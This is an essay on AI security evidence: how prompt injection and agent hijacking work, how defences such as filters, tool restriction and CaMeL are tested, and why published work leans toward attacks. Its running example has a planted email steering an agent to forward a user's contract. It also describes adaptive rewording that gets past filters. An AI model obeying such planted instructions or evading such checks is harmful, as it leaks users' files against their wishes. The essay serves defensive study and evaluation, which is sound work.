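# Why AI security evidence skews toward attacks, and how to measure defences fairly

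## What counts as an attack, a defence and a successful test

AI security is the study of how people can turn AI systems against their users or developers, and how to prevent it. Much of the current work concerns large language models, which take in text and produce text, and AI agents, which are language models that use tools such as email, files or a browser over several steps. Researchers have demonstrated many attacks but established few defences. Whether that imbalance reflects the systems themselves or the way people study them depends on the evidence for each attack and defence, so this section begins with what a reader would need to know before believing that either one works.

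### An inbox with a planted message

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise the morning's email. The model receives the request and a description of the tools it may use, then writes a tool call, here one that fetches the inbox. Ordinary software runs the call and adds the result to the text the model is working from. The model then writes either another call, which repeats the loop, or a final answer. Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026) point out in *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* that one bad decision in this loop can change a file or a stored memory that the agent reads later, so security depends on the permissions and tools around the model as well as on the model.

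Now suppose one of the messages comes from a stranger and contains an instruction to forward a contract from the user's cloud drive to an outside address. If the agent complies, the stranger gets the contract without logging in to anything. This is an indirect prompt injection, which means instructions planted in content an agent reads and meant to make it act against its user. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) introduced the concept, and its scenarios included assistants that read and send email. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US government's standards agency, NIST, calls this "agent hijacking" in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*.

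The attack is possible because the user's request and the stranger's email reach the model as one stretch of text. NIST's (2025) taxonomy of attacks on machine learning likens the flaw to SQL injection, an old attack on websites that paste a visitor's input into a database command. The database then runs part of the input as if the site's owner had written it. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) explains that programmers can prevent SQL injection by setting the structure of the command before any input goes in. Natural language, however, has no grammar that would mark where the user's instructions end and the stranger's begin.

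A jailbreak, by contrast, is an input that a user gives a model to make it produce what its developer meant it to refuse. People confuse the two often enough that the programmer Simon Willison wrote a post about it (Willison, 2024). The user is the attacker in a jailbreak but the victim in the email case. A jailbreak usually produces text, and somebody has to judge whether it is harmful, whereas the email attack succeeds if the contract leaves the drive. A model that resists one may not resist the other. For example, a model that reliably refuses to explain how to make a weapon may still forward the contract, because forwarding files is an ordinary task for an assistant.

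### What the attacker has to work with

A threat model describes what the attacker knows, controls, wants and can spend. NIST distinguishes control over the training data, the model itself, the queries it receives and the outside resources it reads. The stranger in the example needs to control only one outside resource, the body of a single email.

An attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box access, where they can inspect the model's internals, to black-box access, where they see only its outputs. Smaller details, such as the user's name, can also matter. In *AgentDojo*, a test environment for agents, Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) planted messages to attack an agent running OpenAI's GPT-4o and varied how the messages named the user and the model. The attack succeeded 45.8% of the time when the messages named neither and 47.7% of the time when they named both correctly. A wrong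 user name cut the success rate by about half, to 23.2%.

The attack budget is the queries, computing, money and human time an attacker may spend in a test. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) give their attacker a large budget. They argue that a defence that fails after a day on a cluster of graphics processors is far less secure than cryptography. This standard is demanding, and a firm worried mainly about mass-mailed spam could reasonably adopt a lower one, provided it says so. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that many disagreements about whether a defence works are really about the threat model. In their own threat model, the attacker knows which defence is in place and controls at least one source that the agent reads, but cannot touch the model's weights or the software that enforces the rules.

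### Four kinds of defence

The easiest defence to add is extra prompting. The developer wraps each email in special markers and instructs the model to ignore any commands between them, or repeats the user's request after the email so that it comes last. Neither step needs access to the model's internals. Debenedetti and colleagues were surprised to find that several defences improved the agent's ordinary work in their tests, presumably by putting more emphasis on the original request. But the added prompting is only more text, so the model may still follow commands in the email, and the researchers doubted that repeating the request would stop an attacker who had planned for it.

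Developers also train the model itself on examples in which the data contain planted instructions and the right response is to carry on with the user's task. They hope that a model that has learned to ignore a few thousand such instructions will also ignore instructions worded in ways it wasn't trained on.

A filter is a separate program, usually a smaller model, that checks the email before the agent acts on it and stops the run if the text looks like an injection. Developers can add one to almost any agent. A filter can miss a planted instruction that reads like routine office procedure. It can also flag a harmless newsletter, in which case the user gets no summary. The detector that Debenedetti and colleagues tried raised so many false alarms that it seriously reduced the agent's usefulness.

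When enforcement is outside the model, ordinary code decides which actions the agent may take, whatever the model tries to do. Debenedetti and colleagues tested a simple version. Before reading any mail, the model picks the tools that the request requires, and the software withholds the rest. An agent asked to summarise email gets only a tool for reading it, so it cannot follow the stranger's instruction to forward mail. This lowered attack success to 7.5%. In 17% of their test cases, the user's task required the same tool as the attack, so the defence could not help. The same would be true if the user had asked the agent to answer the mail.

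CaMeL, a more elaborate design from 2025, splits the work between two models. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), one model sees only the user's request and writes the plan, while the other reads the untrusted mail and has no tools. A custom interpreter, which is ordinary code, records where each piece of data came from and checks it against a policy before every tool call, so that an address taken from the stranger's email cannot become the recipient of the contract unnoticed. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes the plan as a Python program. Narisetty and colleagues report that 77% of tasks were completed with the defence and 84% without it, and that the defence gave the models well over twice as much text to process. The design also has gaps, because the second model can still return a false summary, and some requests, such as "if this is a meeting invitation,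 put it in my calendar", require the untrusted email to trigger an action.

### The measures, with small numbers

A hypothetical test uses 100 inboxes, each with a clean copy and a copy containing a planted message. The tester runs the agent first without a filter and then with one. All the figures in this table are invented.

| Term | Meaning | In the invented test |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended baseline | The same system, tasks and attacker with the defence removed | The contract leaves 40 of 100 inboxes: 40% |
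| Attack success rate | The share of attack attempts or test cases in which the attacker's goal is reached | With the filter on, 10 of 100: 10% |
| Success within k attempts | The share of test cases in which at least one of k attempts succeeds | With the filter on and five messages tried per inbox, 25 of 100: 25% |
| Benign utility | The share of ordinary tasks the system completes when nobody attacks it | 90 good summaries from clean inboxes without the filter, 80 with it |
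| False alarms | Harmless inputs that the defence blocks | The filter stops 12 of 100 clean inboxes: 12% |
| Static attack set | A fixed list of attacks written without regard to the defence | The messages behind every figure above |
| Adaptive attack | An attack designed or optimised against this particular defence | The attacker rewords the message until the filter passes it, and wins in 35 of 100: 35% |

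Reporting only that the filter "holds attack success to 10%" doesn't show how much the filter helped, because the agent might have resisted 90% of attacks without it. Here the baseline attack success of 40% rules that out. The 10% figure also leaves out the ten good summaries lost because of the filter. The defence delta is the change from the baseline in security, useful work and cost, and its calculation comes later.

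Success rates also depend on how repeated attempts are counted. Five messages in each of 100 inboxes make 500 attempts. If 50 succeed, spread across 25 inboxes, the rate per attempt is 10%, but a quarter of the inboxes have lost a contract. If every attempt were an independent draw with the same chance *p*, the chance of success within *k* attempts would be 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, or 41% for five tries at 10%. In practice, successes tend to cluster, because attacks work repeatedly in some cases and never in others. CAISI ran five attacker goals 25 times each and saw average success rise from 57% to 80%. Independent draws at 57% would have raised it to nearly 100%, so some of the goals must have been resistant to repeated attempts.

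The gap between static and adaptive attacks can be even wider. CAISI tested an agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from October 2024, and the strongest stock attack succeeded in 11% of cases. Testers then used some of the tasks to write new attacks for that model, which succeeded 81% of the time on tasks they had held back. The model is long out of date, but a low success rate for stock attacks can still hide a weakness to adaptive ones. Nasr and colleagues have since broken most of the twelve defences they tested, the majority of which had reported attack success rates near zero.

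### AgentDojo

Many of the results in this field come from AgentDojo, which Debenedetti and colleagues released in 2024. It simulates four settings: an office workspace with email, calendar and files; the messaging service Slack; a travel agency; and a bank. The agent gets working tools and made-up data. There are 97 user tasks, such as counting the day's appointments, and 27 injection tasks, which are attacker goals such as sending a security code to an outside address. Within each setting, the benchmark pairs every user task with every injection task. The workspace, for instance, has 40 user tasks and 6 injection tasks, which makes 240 cases. The four settings have 629 cases in total.

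For each case, the software puts the attacker's text in a spot that an outsider could plausibly control and that the agent will read while doing its task. Code then scores the run by comparing the state of the simulated world before and after, checking whether the email was sent or the money moved. Debenedetti and colleagues decided against using a language model as judge because an injection that fools the agent might fool the judge too. They report benign utility, the attack success rate, and utility under attack, which is the share of cases in which the agent finishes the user's task despite the planted text and with no harmful side effects. Other work defines utility under attack more loosely. *SecOPD* (2026) counts only success at the user's task, so a case in which the agent writes a good summary and also forwards the contract counts toward both utility under attack and the attack success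 rate.

Two AgentDojo percentages may be based on different cases, because the benchmark has grown. The version that *SecOPD* describes has 949 cases, and all the added ones are in the workspace, which went from 240 to 560. Some of the new attacker goals there involve stealing data in bulk and came from NIST's extension, *agentdojo inspect*. AgentDojo's tasks also average only three steps, according to *AgentDyn* (2026), so it is a weak guide to agents that work for hours. Its overall average covers very different situations. Against GPT-4o in 2024, attacks succeeded in 92% of the Slack cases, but one travel goal, to book an expensive hotel and email out the user's personal details, never succeeded, often because the agent did only one of the two.

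### Reading a claim

An attack paper has to define whether a half-finished attack, like the hotel job, counts as a success. *Render Before Reading* (2026) separates strict success, where the agent completes the attacker's goal with the right details, from relaxed success, which also counts attempts. If an agent tries to forward the contract but gets the address wrong, the attack fails on the strict count, though its owner would hardly consider the agent secure. An attack can also score low because the agent isn't capable of the task. To check for this, AgentDojo also runs the attacker's goals as ordinary requests, as *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) notes. A claim that an attack works should therefore specify at least the system and version attacked, the attacker's access and number of tries, and the exact event that the testers counted as a success.

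A claim that a defence works needs all of that, plus the undefended baseline, the effect on ordinary tasks, and whether the attacker knew about the defence and had the chance to respond to it. Narisetty and colleagues, who work for a security company, tested Progent, a defence that checks each tool call against a set of rules. They used an agent with a small open model and eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo settings. In the workspace setting, attack success was 0% both with and without Progent, so the defence had no successful attacks to stop. Without the baseline, the 0% would have made Progent look like a perfect defence. The records of a typical run showed that the planted text reached the model, which simply answered the user's question, even though it could achieve three of the six attacker goals when asked directly. Progent also roughly halved the share of user tasks the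 agent completed in that setting, from 56.3% to 28.5%.

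## Why an attack is easier to prove and to publish

A researcher can prove that an attack on the email agent works by finding one message that makes it forward the contract, but proving that a filter protects the agent requires ruling out every message an attacker could write within the threat model. Protection would be harder to prove even if reviewers were fair and researchers preferred building defences. Some researchers also blame the skew toward attacks on how the field awards publications and prestige, but the evidence for that is much thinner.

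### One message against all of them

The attack claim is that at least one message allowed by the threat model gets the attacker what they want, and the defence claim is that no allowed message does. One working message therefore proves the attack claim and disproves the defence claim. A thousand failed attempts prove neither, because the threat model allows far more messages than anyone could try.

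As Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argued in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (2016), an observation can show that a system is insecure, but none can show that an arbitrary system is secure. Herley had used a six-character lowercase password at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident. The password may be secure, or it may be weak and nobody has guessed it yet. In *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*, Herley and van Oorschot connect this to the problem of induction, in which seeing any number of white swans doesn't prove that all swans are white.

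An attack claim is easy to prove only if it is narrow. One recorded run proves that a particular message once made a particular agent forward a file. But language models vary from run to run, so that success may have been a fluke, and it is weak evidence about other agents. A researcher who claims that an attack works 80% of the time, or that agents in general are vulnerable to it, is generalising from a sample, which must be large and representative enough to support the claim.

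A defence claim can be more modest than "no message works". For example, a tester can show by counting that a filter lowers attack success from 40% to 10% on a stated list of messages. But readers are wrong to assume that the 10% applies to attackers in general.

### What 300 failed attacks establish

Failed attacks are still evidence of a defence's strength, and statistics can quantify it. Suppose a tester draws 300 messages at random from a large collection of attacks and the filter stops them all. If a share *p* of the collection would get through, the chance of no success in 300 draws is (1 − *p*)^300. That chance is 5% when *p* is 0.99%, and smaller for any higher *p*. The tester can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that less than about 1% of the collection would get through.

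The same reasoning gives an upper limit of roughly 3/*n* for any test with *n* trials and no successes, as long as *n* is more than about 30. This "rule of three" works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. With 3,000 failed attacks, the limit drops to 0.1%.

Drug researchers use the rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that regulators' guidance recommends it. A related guide, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, advises readers who see "zero events" to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they followed, and for how long. The same questions apply to a filter with a perfect score.

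Even taken at face value, a limit of 1% is not very reassuring. If the true rate were 1%, the same calculation the tester used shows that an attacker who sent 300 independently drawn messages would have a 95% chance of at least one success.

The limit also assumes that the trials are independent, which benchmark cases seldom are. AgentDojo's original 629 cases share only 27 attacker goals. If a filter stopped all 629, the rule would give a limit of about 0.5%. But if cases with the same goal tend to succeed or fail together, the effective sample is closer to 27, and the limit rises to about 10%. If every case also used the same wording, the tester has sampled only one wording, and its failure is compatible with an attack success rate of up to 95% for wordings in general.

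An adaptive attacker breaks a more basic condition, which is that future attacks resemble the ones in the test. If an attacker could word a request in 10,000 ways and 20 of them get past the filter, a test with 300 random wordings would miss all 20 a little over half the time, and the tester would report no successful attacks. An attacker who can see whether each attempt worked can keep trying until one does. Random guessing would take about 500 tries on average, and any hint about which wordings came close would shorten the search. The attacker can then send the successful message to every inbox with the same filter.

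The tester's limit was correct, since only 0.2% of the wordings work, but it applies only to wordings chosen at random, and the attacker no longer chooses that way. Medicine has no real equivalent of this problem, because a drug's side effects don't change in response to being tested in a trial. A longer list of stock attacks doesn't fix the problem either, because 30,000 failures would only tighten the limit for stock attacks. Attacks written for the particular system can succeed far more often, as they did in CAISI's tests.

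### Guarantees that do not depend on sampling

A defender can avoid this problem by reasoning about the system instead of sampling attacks. For example, if the agent's software supplies only the tool for reading mail, no wording can make it run a sending tool. This holds for every message in *A*, including ones nobody has thought of, because the argument depends only on the code.

The guarantee holds only if the software has no bug that lets the model reach other tools, the reading tool has no side channel through which data could leave, and the user's task does not need the sending tool. Even then, it does not guarantee that the user is safe, because a stranger's email could still make the agent write a false summary.

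Formal proofs have the same structure. *Guarantees in Security* (Böhme, 2024) explains that a proof guarantees stated properties within a model of the system if stated assumptions are met. One example is seL4, an operating-system kernel, the core program that controls what other programs may do. Its developers wrote 8,700 lines of code and 200,000 lines of proof, and proved among other things that the kernel kept secrets confidential. The Spectre attack appeared four years later. It infers secrets from tiny differences in how long a processor takes to run code, and the proof did not cover timing. The developers would have had to define and prove further properties to restore the guarantee, and Böhme expects there will always be some property that nobody has thought to list.

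Herley divides the assumptions behind such proofs by how people could find out that they are wrong. If a designer wrongly assumes that an attacker cannot do something, such as solve a certain mathematical problem quickly, a successful attack will eventually expose the mistake and the threat model gets corrected. But no observation will ever show that a designer was too pessimistic in assuming that an attacker can do something, such as steal a file of scrambled passwords, so a threat model that is too strong can stay in use indefinitely.

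A guarantee about an agent at least lets people check a short list of assumptions instead of an endless supply of possible messages. This is a good reason to prefer enforcement outside the model where the task allows it. Where the task requires the model to judge whether a message is trustworthy, testers still have to sample messages and search for attacks.

### Zhang's account of the incentives

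Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, argues that the field's rewards add to this logical asymmetry. Zhang observes that a defence claim implicitly covers all attacks, whereas an attack claim needs only one case that works, and describes several ways in which this and other differences favour people who write attack papers.

Researchers can produce something new more easily with attacks than with defences. They can apply a known technique to each newly released model and present the result as a contribution. A new defence has to keep working against attackers who adapt. Zhang's example is membership inference, which means working out whether a particular text was in a model's training data. A review that Zhang cites found a surge of such attacks after the first GPT models came out, many of them with weak or flawed evaluations.

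Reviewers also judge attacks and defences by different standards. An attack can succeed by breaking one version of one model in favourable conditions, but reviewers expect a defence to work in more realistic conditions, across many models, datasets and attackers, without making the system slower or less useful. Zhang points to attacks that reconstruct private training data from the updates participants share when they train a model together. These attacks are often strongest when each update comes from a single training example, which is a convenient condition for the attacker.

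Zhang thinks attack papers are also easier to write up and hold their value longer. They tell a clear story about a system that people trusted and that failed. A defence paper usually reports that a method withstood everything its authors tried, and the next attack may overturn that result. An attack paper can keep its prestige after developers have fixed the flaw, because readers treat it as an insight into how such systems fail. Defence authors may also have to show that their method doesn't weaken some other protection. Formal guarantees help only to a limited extent, since methods that give meaningful guarantees for small models often don't scale cleanly to larger ones.

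An attack can also take fewer resources than a defence. Researchers can extract a neural network from a chip by taking physical measurements while it runs, using fairly accessible laboratory equipment, but stopping them may require redesigning the hardware. A university group can carry out the attack but is badly placed to redesign the chip, and companies that build protections often keep them private.

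Zhang's only data for this are counts of the attack and defence papers cited in reviews of the field. The reviews cite more attack papers, but the counts don't explain why. The number of published papers depends on how many are written, submitted and accepted, and Zhang's explanation involves all three. The difference in logic could also produce an imbalance, even if reviewers were unbiased.

The arguments about evaluation and cost have some outside support, because the reviews Zhang cites document cases of convenient test conditions and expensive fixes. But Zhang chose these cases as illustrations, so they don't show how common the pattern is. The arguments about novelty, ease of publication and prestige are plausible but rest mostly on reasoning. Zhang cites no measurement of how reviewers score attack and defence papers, and so writes only that publication incentives "likely" make the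 imbalance worse.

Zhang also considers the innocent explanation that a young field has to learn how systems fail before anyone can protect them. Zhang replies that researchers have studied adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly so that a model misreads them) and membership inference for years, so this explanation is now less convincing for those topics. It seems stronger for agents that use tools, which are much newer and keep gaining abilities that nobody has yet tried to abuse.

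### What reviewers report

If reviewers favour attacks, members of programme committees, who review conference submissions and decide which to accept, ought to have noticed. In *Flawed, but like democracy we don't have a better system*, Soneji, Kokulu and colleagues (2022) interviewed 21 people who had served on the committees of the four leading security conferences. The 21 were among 70 people invited at random from 313 who had served at least twice.

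Nineteen of the 21 interviewees look for novelty when they judge a paper, but only nine named correctness as a criterion. Together they listed 16 criteria for evaluating papers and 52 different red flags that get a paper rejected, and two thought that reviewers tend to look for reasons to reject. Some of the red flags probably hurt defence papers more than attack papers. For example, reviewers who dislike "incremental papers" will often dislike work that makes an existing system somewhat harder to attack. But the red flags also include testing under conditions that suit the result, which is the fault that Zhang finds in attack papers.

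One interviewee, a professor who had chaired a committee, said that attack papers get more importance and acceptance than defence papers at the top four conferences. The researchers' summary table lists another former chair beside the remark. None of their listed interview questions asked about attacks versus defences, so the interviewees seem to have raised the topic themselves. That makes it more likely that they meant what they said, but it doesn't show how many of the others would have agreed. The interviews also covered computer security as a whole and took place between November 2019 and March 2020, before language-model agents were a research topic.

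Little newer work has replaced the interviews. Doupé, a co-author of the interview study, gave a talk on it in 2025, *An Analysis of the Peer Review Process in Security*, and the abstract still described it as the first qualitative study of peer review in computer security.

A more recent account suggests that a working attack is far from enough to get a paper accepted. In *Reviewing at S&P 2026*, a committee member describes reviewing 20 submissions to the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, one of the four leading security conferences. Many reported real, previously unknown vulnerabilities, but the committee rejected most of those. The reviewer's usual complaint was that they read like technical reports, with a vague threat model and no clear research question. The committee accepted only two of the 20. One of these also had little scientific content, but the committee accepted it because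 its vulnerabilities were so serious.

That exception fits Zhang's account, since a severe vulnerability can apparently make up for weak framing. A defence seems to have no equivalent, because its importance depends on the evidence that it works. However, the conference as a whole accepted only about one submission in eight. The reviewer doesn't say how many of the 20 papers proposed defences or how those fared, so the rejections show that attack papers are hard to publish, but not whether defence papers are harder.

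Simha Sethumadhavan, a computer scientist at Columbia University, comes closest to describing a bias against defences. On the blog Computer Architecture Today, Sethumadhavan caricatures a reviewer who wants every defence to stop the strongest conceivable attacker, rejects any that has a weakness or raises false alarms, and sees no point in publishing one that somebody will break within a year. Sethumadhavan, who has served on nearly twenty committees, says that no real reviewer fits the whole caricature, but that "shades" of it turn up occasionally. This is one informed person's impression, not a measurement of how often such reviews occur.

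Newer research on how the security field works has mostly addressed other questions. Hosseini, Böttger and colleagues (2026) presented *This Paper is Quite Unusual* at the first workshop on security metascience, the study of how security research is done. They argue that reviewers equate novelty with technical innovation, which makes studies of the field hard to publish at its main conferences. If they are right, this helps explain why there is so little evidence about reviewers' preferences. That view of novelty doesn't favour attacks as such, because a new defence can be technically innovative too.

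*Reflection, Education, Consistency* (2026) used interviews to study ethics procedures at security conferences, some of which state that they may reject unethical papers. Such rules could even make attack research harder to publish, since breaking into a live system raises harder ethical questions than protecting one. But the interviewers asked about ethics, not about whether reviewers prefer attack or defence papers.

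None of this work isolates a preference for attacks. To test for one, a conference could label submissions as attack or defence papers and compare decisions on papers of similar quality. Researchers could also ask reviewers to score pairs of abstracts that differ only in whether they present an attack or a defence. Even equal acceptance rates wouldn't rule out a preference, because authors who expect a hostile reception may submit only their strongest defence papers or stop working on defences.

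### The case for strict standards

If reviewers do demand more from defences, they may be right to. Developers may waste time on an exaggerated attack, but an exaggerated defence can leave users worse off than no defence. For example, a user may connect an agent to a drive full of contracts because a filter is supposed to make that safe, when they would not have connected it without the filter.

Reviewers have also accepted defence papers with elementary mistakes. *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024* (Carlini, 2024) examines one that the symposium accepted that year. The defence was supposed to help a model recognise handwritten digits even when an attacker alters the image. Carlini, who has broken more than 30 published defences, started with the defence paper's claim of over 60% accuracy when the attacker may change every pixel by up to 0.5, on a scale from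 0 (black) to 1 (white). With that much freedom, an attacker can turn every image into the same grey square. The model can then only guess among ten digits, and will be right about 10% of the time.

Carlini then changed one line of the authors' code, and the model's accuracy under attack fell to 0%. The authors responded with new components that the paper had not described. Carlini broke that version and the next one, changing one line each time. A year earlier, the symposium had accepted a defence paper whose authors reported resistance to pixel changes of 2.5, on a scale that only runs from 0 to 1.

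These cases are hard to reconcile with Zhang's account of defences being held to a standard that few can meet, because at least some reviewers at a leading conference missed errors that simple arithmetic would have caught. Two papers are too few to show how often this happens, but they are consistent with a complaint from six of Soneji and colleagues' interviewees that decisions on mid-range papers are close to random. One reviewer may reject a defence paper for any weakness, while another may never check its evaluation.

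Carlini thinks most security defences will eventually be broken, but that breaking them should usually take an interesting new attack. Reviewers can insist on competent testing without requiring that a defence stop every attacker. Sethumadhavan argues that a defence against weaker attackers is a reasonable choice if it takes few resources compared with those it forces them to spend. A filter that takes few resources and stops only mass-mailed injections, not more sophisticated ones, could meet that standard, as long as its developers don't claim it does more.

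The same care should apply to attacks, because exaggerated ones can also do lasting damage. Herley points out that a single successful attack refutes the claim that a defence is sufficient, but nothing refutes the claim that a defence is necessary. Refuting it would require observing that a system is secure without the defence, and nobody can observe that a system is secure. New attacks therefore keep adding to the list of recommended defences, and nothing removes any. Herley's example is the advice to use a different strong password for every account, which for 100 accounts means remembering as much random information as the first 1,362 digits of pi.

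Herley's remedy is to state the conditions under which a measure should make a visible difference, so that a test could show that it doesn't. A developer might claim that a filter cuts the share of inboxes that lose a contract from 40% to 10% when an attacker who doesn't know about the filter sends each inbox one stock message. Other researchers could check this claim about as easily as they could check an attack. An adaptive attack that got through would not refute the claim, though a user who expects adaptive attackers would still have no reason to rely on the filter.

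## Counts of attack and defence papers

Zhang's argument about incentives starts from the claim that researchers publish more on attacking AI systems than on defending them. The data support this for AI security as a whole, though the size of the gap depends heavily on which reviews are counted. For AI agents, several counts are much closer to even, and some include more defence papers than attack papers.

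### Zhang's count

Zhang started from 16 systematisation-of-knowledge papers (SoKs), which review and organise existing research on a fairly mature topic, such as speech recognition, model theft or jailbreak filters. Zhang then labelled the works in their bibliographies by hand, using the title and the SoK's description, and the abstract if those left doubt. A paper counted as an attack if its main contribution was to find, demonstrate, improve or evaluate a way of exploiting a weakness. It counted as a defence if its main contribution was to prevent, detect, mitigate or certify against such exploitation. Zhang put surveys, benchmarks, datasets and papers without a dominant side in a third group and excluded them from the analysis. Removing duplicates left 644 attack papers and 518 defence papers, a ratio of 1.24 to 1.

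Zhang also counted the attack and defence papers in further surveys, of which there were 21 according to the text. The ratio of attack to defence papers averaged 2.15 to 1 across the 15 surveys for which Zhang calculated it.

The SoK papers divide unevenly by where they appeared. Security venues account for 189 attack papers and 90 defence papers, or 2.10 to 1, and AI venues for 332 and 297, or 1.12 to 1. Individual conferences differ much more:

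| Field | Conference | Attack papers per defence paper |
|---|---|---|
| Security | USENIX Security | 3.50 |
| Security | IEEE S&P | 3.00 |
| Security | NDSS | 2.33 |
| Security | ACM CCS | 1.95 |
| Machine learning and general AI | ICLR | 0.95 |
| Machine learning and general AI | ICML | 0.84 |
| Machine learning and general AI | NeurIPS | 0.82 |
| Machine learning and general AI | AAAI | 0.71 |
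| Computer vision | CVPR | 4.64 |
| Computer vision | ICCV | 10.00 |
| Computer vision | ECCV | 17.00 |

All four leading security conferences lean toward attacks, so Zhang doubts that any one conference's reviewing culture is responsible and infers that security research in general favours attacks. But researchers who defend a model by changing how they train it may prefer machine-learning conferences, where the audience trains models. The figures also leave out conference papers that the 16 SoKs did not cite.

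An older count avoids that last problem. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) identified more than 400 papers published over three years at six leading vision and machine-learning venues. About 74% of those at the machine-learning venues dealt with defences, against 40% at the vision venues. Like Zhang's count, this shows a larger share of defence papers in machine learning than in vision, but the gap is smaller. Even if all the remaining vision papers were about attacks, there would be only 1.5 attack papers for each defence paper there. Zhang's ratios of exactly 10 and 17 suggest that the sample included very few defence papers from those two conferences.

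The yearly numbers of attack and defence papers were close until about 2015 and diverged from around 2016. The gap widened between 2017 and 2022 and was largest in 2021. It then narrowed, but Zhang warns against taking this as a recovery for defences. Both counts fall after 2022 because an SoK takes time to write, review and publish, so it misses much of the newest work.

The widening gap is also hard to interpret, because a gap measured in papers grows as the field grows, even if the ratio of attacks to defences stays the same. If researchers went from publishing 12 attack papers and 10 defence papers a year to 120 and 100, the gap would rise from 2 papers to 20 while the ratio remained 1.2. Zhang charts the yearly counts but gives no yearly ratios.

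### How much depends on the choice of reviews

Before deduplication, the counts in Zhang's table of SoKs add up to 787 attack citations and 563 defence citations, or 1.40 to 1. Deduplication removed 143 attack entries but only 45 defence entries, so the SoKs repeat one another's attack papers far more often than one another's defence papers. Someone who reads several SoKs will therefore see the same attacks repeatedly and may overestimate the imbalance.

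Two long bibliographies have a large effect on the ratio of attack to defence citations, though attacks stay ahead when either is left out. A review of black-box attacks supplies 172 attack citations and only 5 defence citations, and leaving it out lowers the ratio to 1.10. A review of certified robustness, which covers methods for proving that small changes to an input cannot change a model's answer, supplies 162 defence citations and 19 attack citations. Leaving out only this review raises the ratio to 1.92.

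The deduplicated total is even less reliable. The table doesn't show how many papers the black-box review shares with the others, so the ratio without that review could be between about 0.91 and 1.20.

Counting reviews instead of papers limits the influence of any one bibliography. In the table, 12 of the 16 SoKs cite more attacks than defences (the text gives 11), and the median SoK cites about 1.8 attack papers for each defence paper. If SoKs were equally likely to lean either way, a split at least this uneven would occur about 8% of the time. This is decent but not conclusive evidence of a skew toward attacks.

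It also assumes that the 16 topics are a fair sample. Zhang observes that the five most attack-heavy SoKs are each about a particular class of attack, while three of the defence-heavy ones are about a defensive method. None is devoted to backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker plants in a model during training and later activates with a trigger. Yet Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, analysed 183 papers on backdoor defences, more than a third of Zhang's deduplicated total for all defences. By their count, 48 of these papers appeared at the four leading security conferences and 133 at AI conferences. They didn't count papers on backdoor attacks, so it is unclear whether a review covering both attacks and defences would have raised or lowered the ratio.

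The figure of 2.15 for the other surveys has similar problems. Zhang's table lists 24 surveys, 21 of which have an attack count. Sixteen have counts for both attack and defence papers, but the table omits the ratio for one of them, a survey of machine unlearning (making a model forget part of its training data) with 14 attack papers and 68 defence papers. Including its ratio lowers the average to 2.03.

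Averaging ratios also inflates the result. If one survey cites five attacks per defence and another cites five defences per attack, the pair is balanced, but the average ratio is 2.6. Adding up the papers in all 16 surveys gives 641 attacks and 442 defences, or 1.45 to 1, which is close to the figure for the SoKs before deduplication.

Three of these surveys cover jailbreak attacks and defences and have similar titles. The one from 2024 has a ratio of 1.77, and the two from 2026 have ratios of 0.81 and 5.13. Much the same literature was available for all three, so most of the difference probably comes from the choice of what to cite. Zhang acknowledges that counting citations in reviews measures how reviewers present the field, not how much research it produces.

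The labels are also uncertain. Zhang reports no measure of agreement between labellers and refers to "annotator(s)", so it is unclear whether there was more than one. Some of the labels are debatable. Zhang classes tools for hiding from facial recognition as attacks because they defeat a recognition system, but their users might call them a privacy defence. Swapping the attack and defence labels in that one SoK lowers the ratio before deduplication from 1.40 to 1.26. The labelling rule also treats the evaluation of an attack as attack research. Nasr and colleagues' work on breaking twelve defences would therefore probably count as an attack paper, although such tests also help people build better defences.

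### Counts for AI agents

None of Zhang's 16 SoKs is about agents. Baek and colleagues reviewed 66 studies of agent security published from 2022 to 2026 and looked closely at 22 that attacked an agent and released some of their materials. Seven of the 22 tested a defence. Baek and colleagues stress that this means only that a defence experiment took place, not that it was broad or that the attacker adapted. They give no number for adaptive tests, but they list "limited adaptive defense evaluation" among the weaknesses of the evidence.

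The counts of 22 attacks and seven defences can't show how much defence research exists, because the search terms and selection criteria favoured attack studies. To be among the 22, a study had to carry out at least one attack on an agent and release an artifact, such as code, attack prompts, test data or scripts. The wider set of 66 included only studies that investigated an attack, a vulnerability or a security risk, or that set out a taxonomy or threat model. A paper proposing a defence also had to meet one of these conditions. The main search terms included "attack", "threat", "poisoning" and "prompt injection" but not "defence". In 15 of the 22 studies, researchers demonstrated an attack on an agent without reporting whether any defence would have stopped it.

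Reviewers who searched for defences found many. For *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026) searched for terms such as "isolation" and "access control" as well as the names of attacks, and found slightly more defence methods than attack methods. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) selected 41 papers on defences against prompt injection alone, including some defences designed for language models in general.

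Three other reviews count attacks and defences in different ways. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) covers robots and other machines that large AI models help to control. *SoK* (Mia, Wu and colleagues, 2026) covers jailbreaks of chatbots and agents. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) lists individual attacks and safeguards, so one paper may contribute several entries.

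| Review | What the reviewers counted | Attacks | Defences | Attacks per defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mia and colleagues | Jailbreak studies or methods found by searching | 271 | 88 | 3.08 |
| Mia and colleagues | Distinct jailbreak attacks and defences after screening | 116 | 63 | 1.84 |
| Liu and colleagues | Robot studies, core topic only | 50 | 36 | 1.39 |
| Liu and colleagues | Robot studies, including related work | 58 | 61 | 0.95 |
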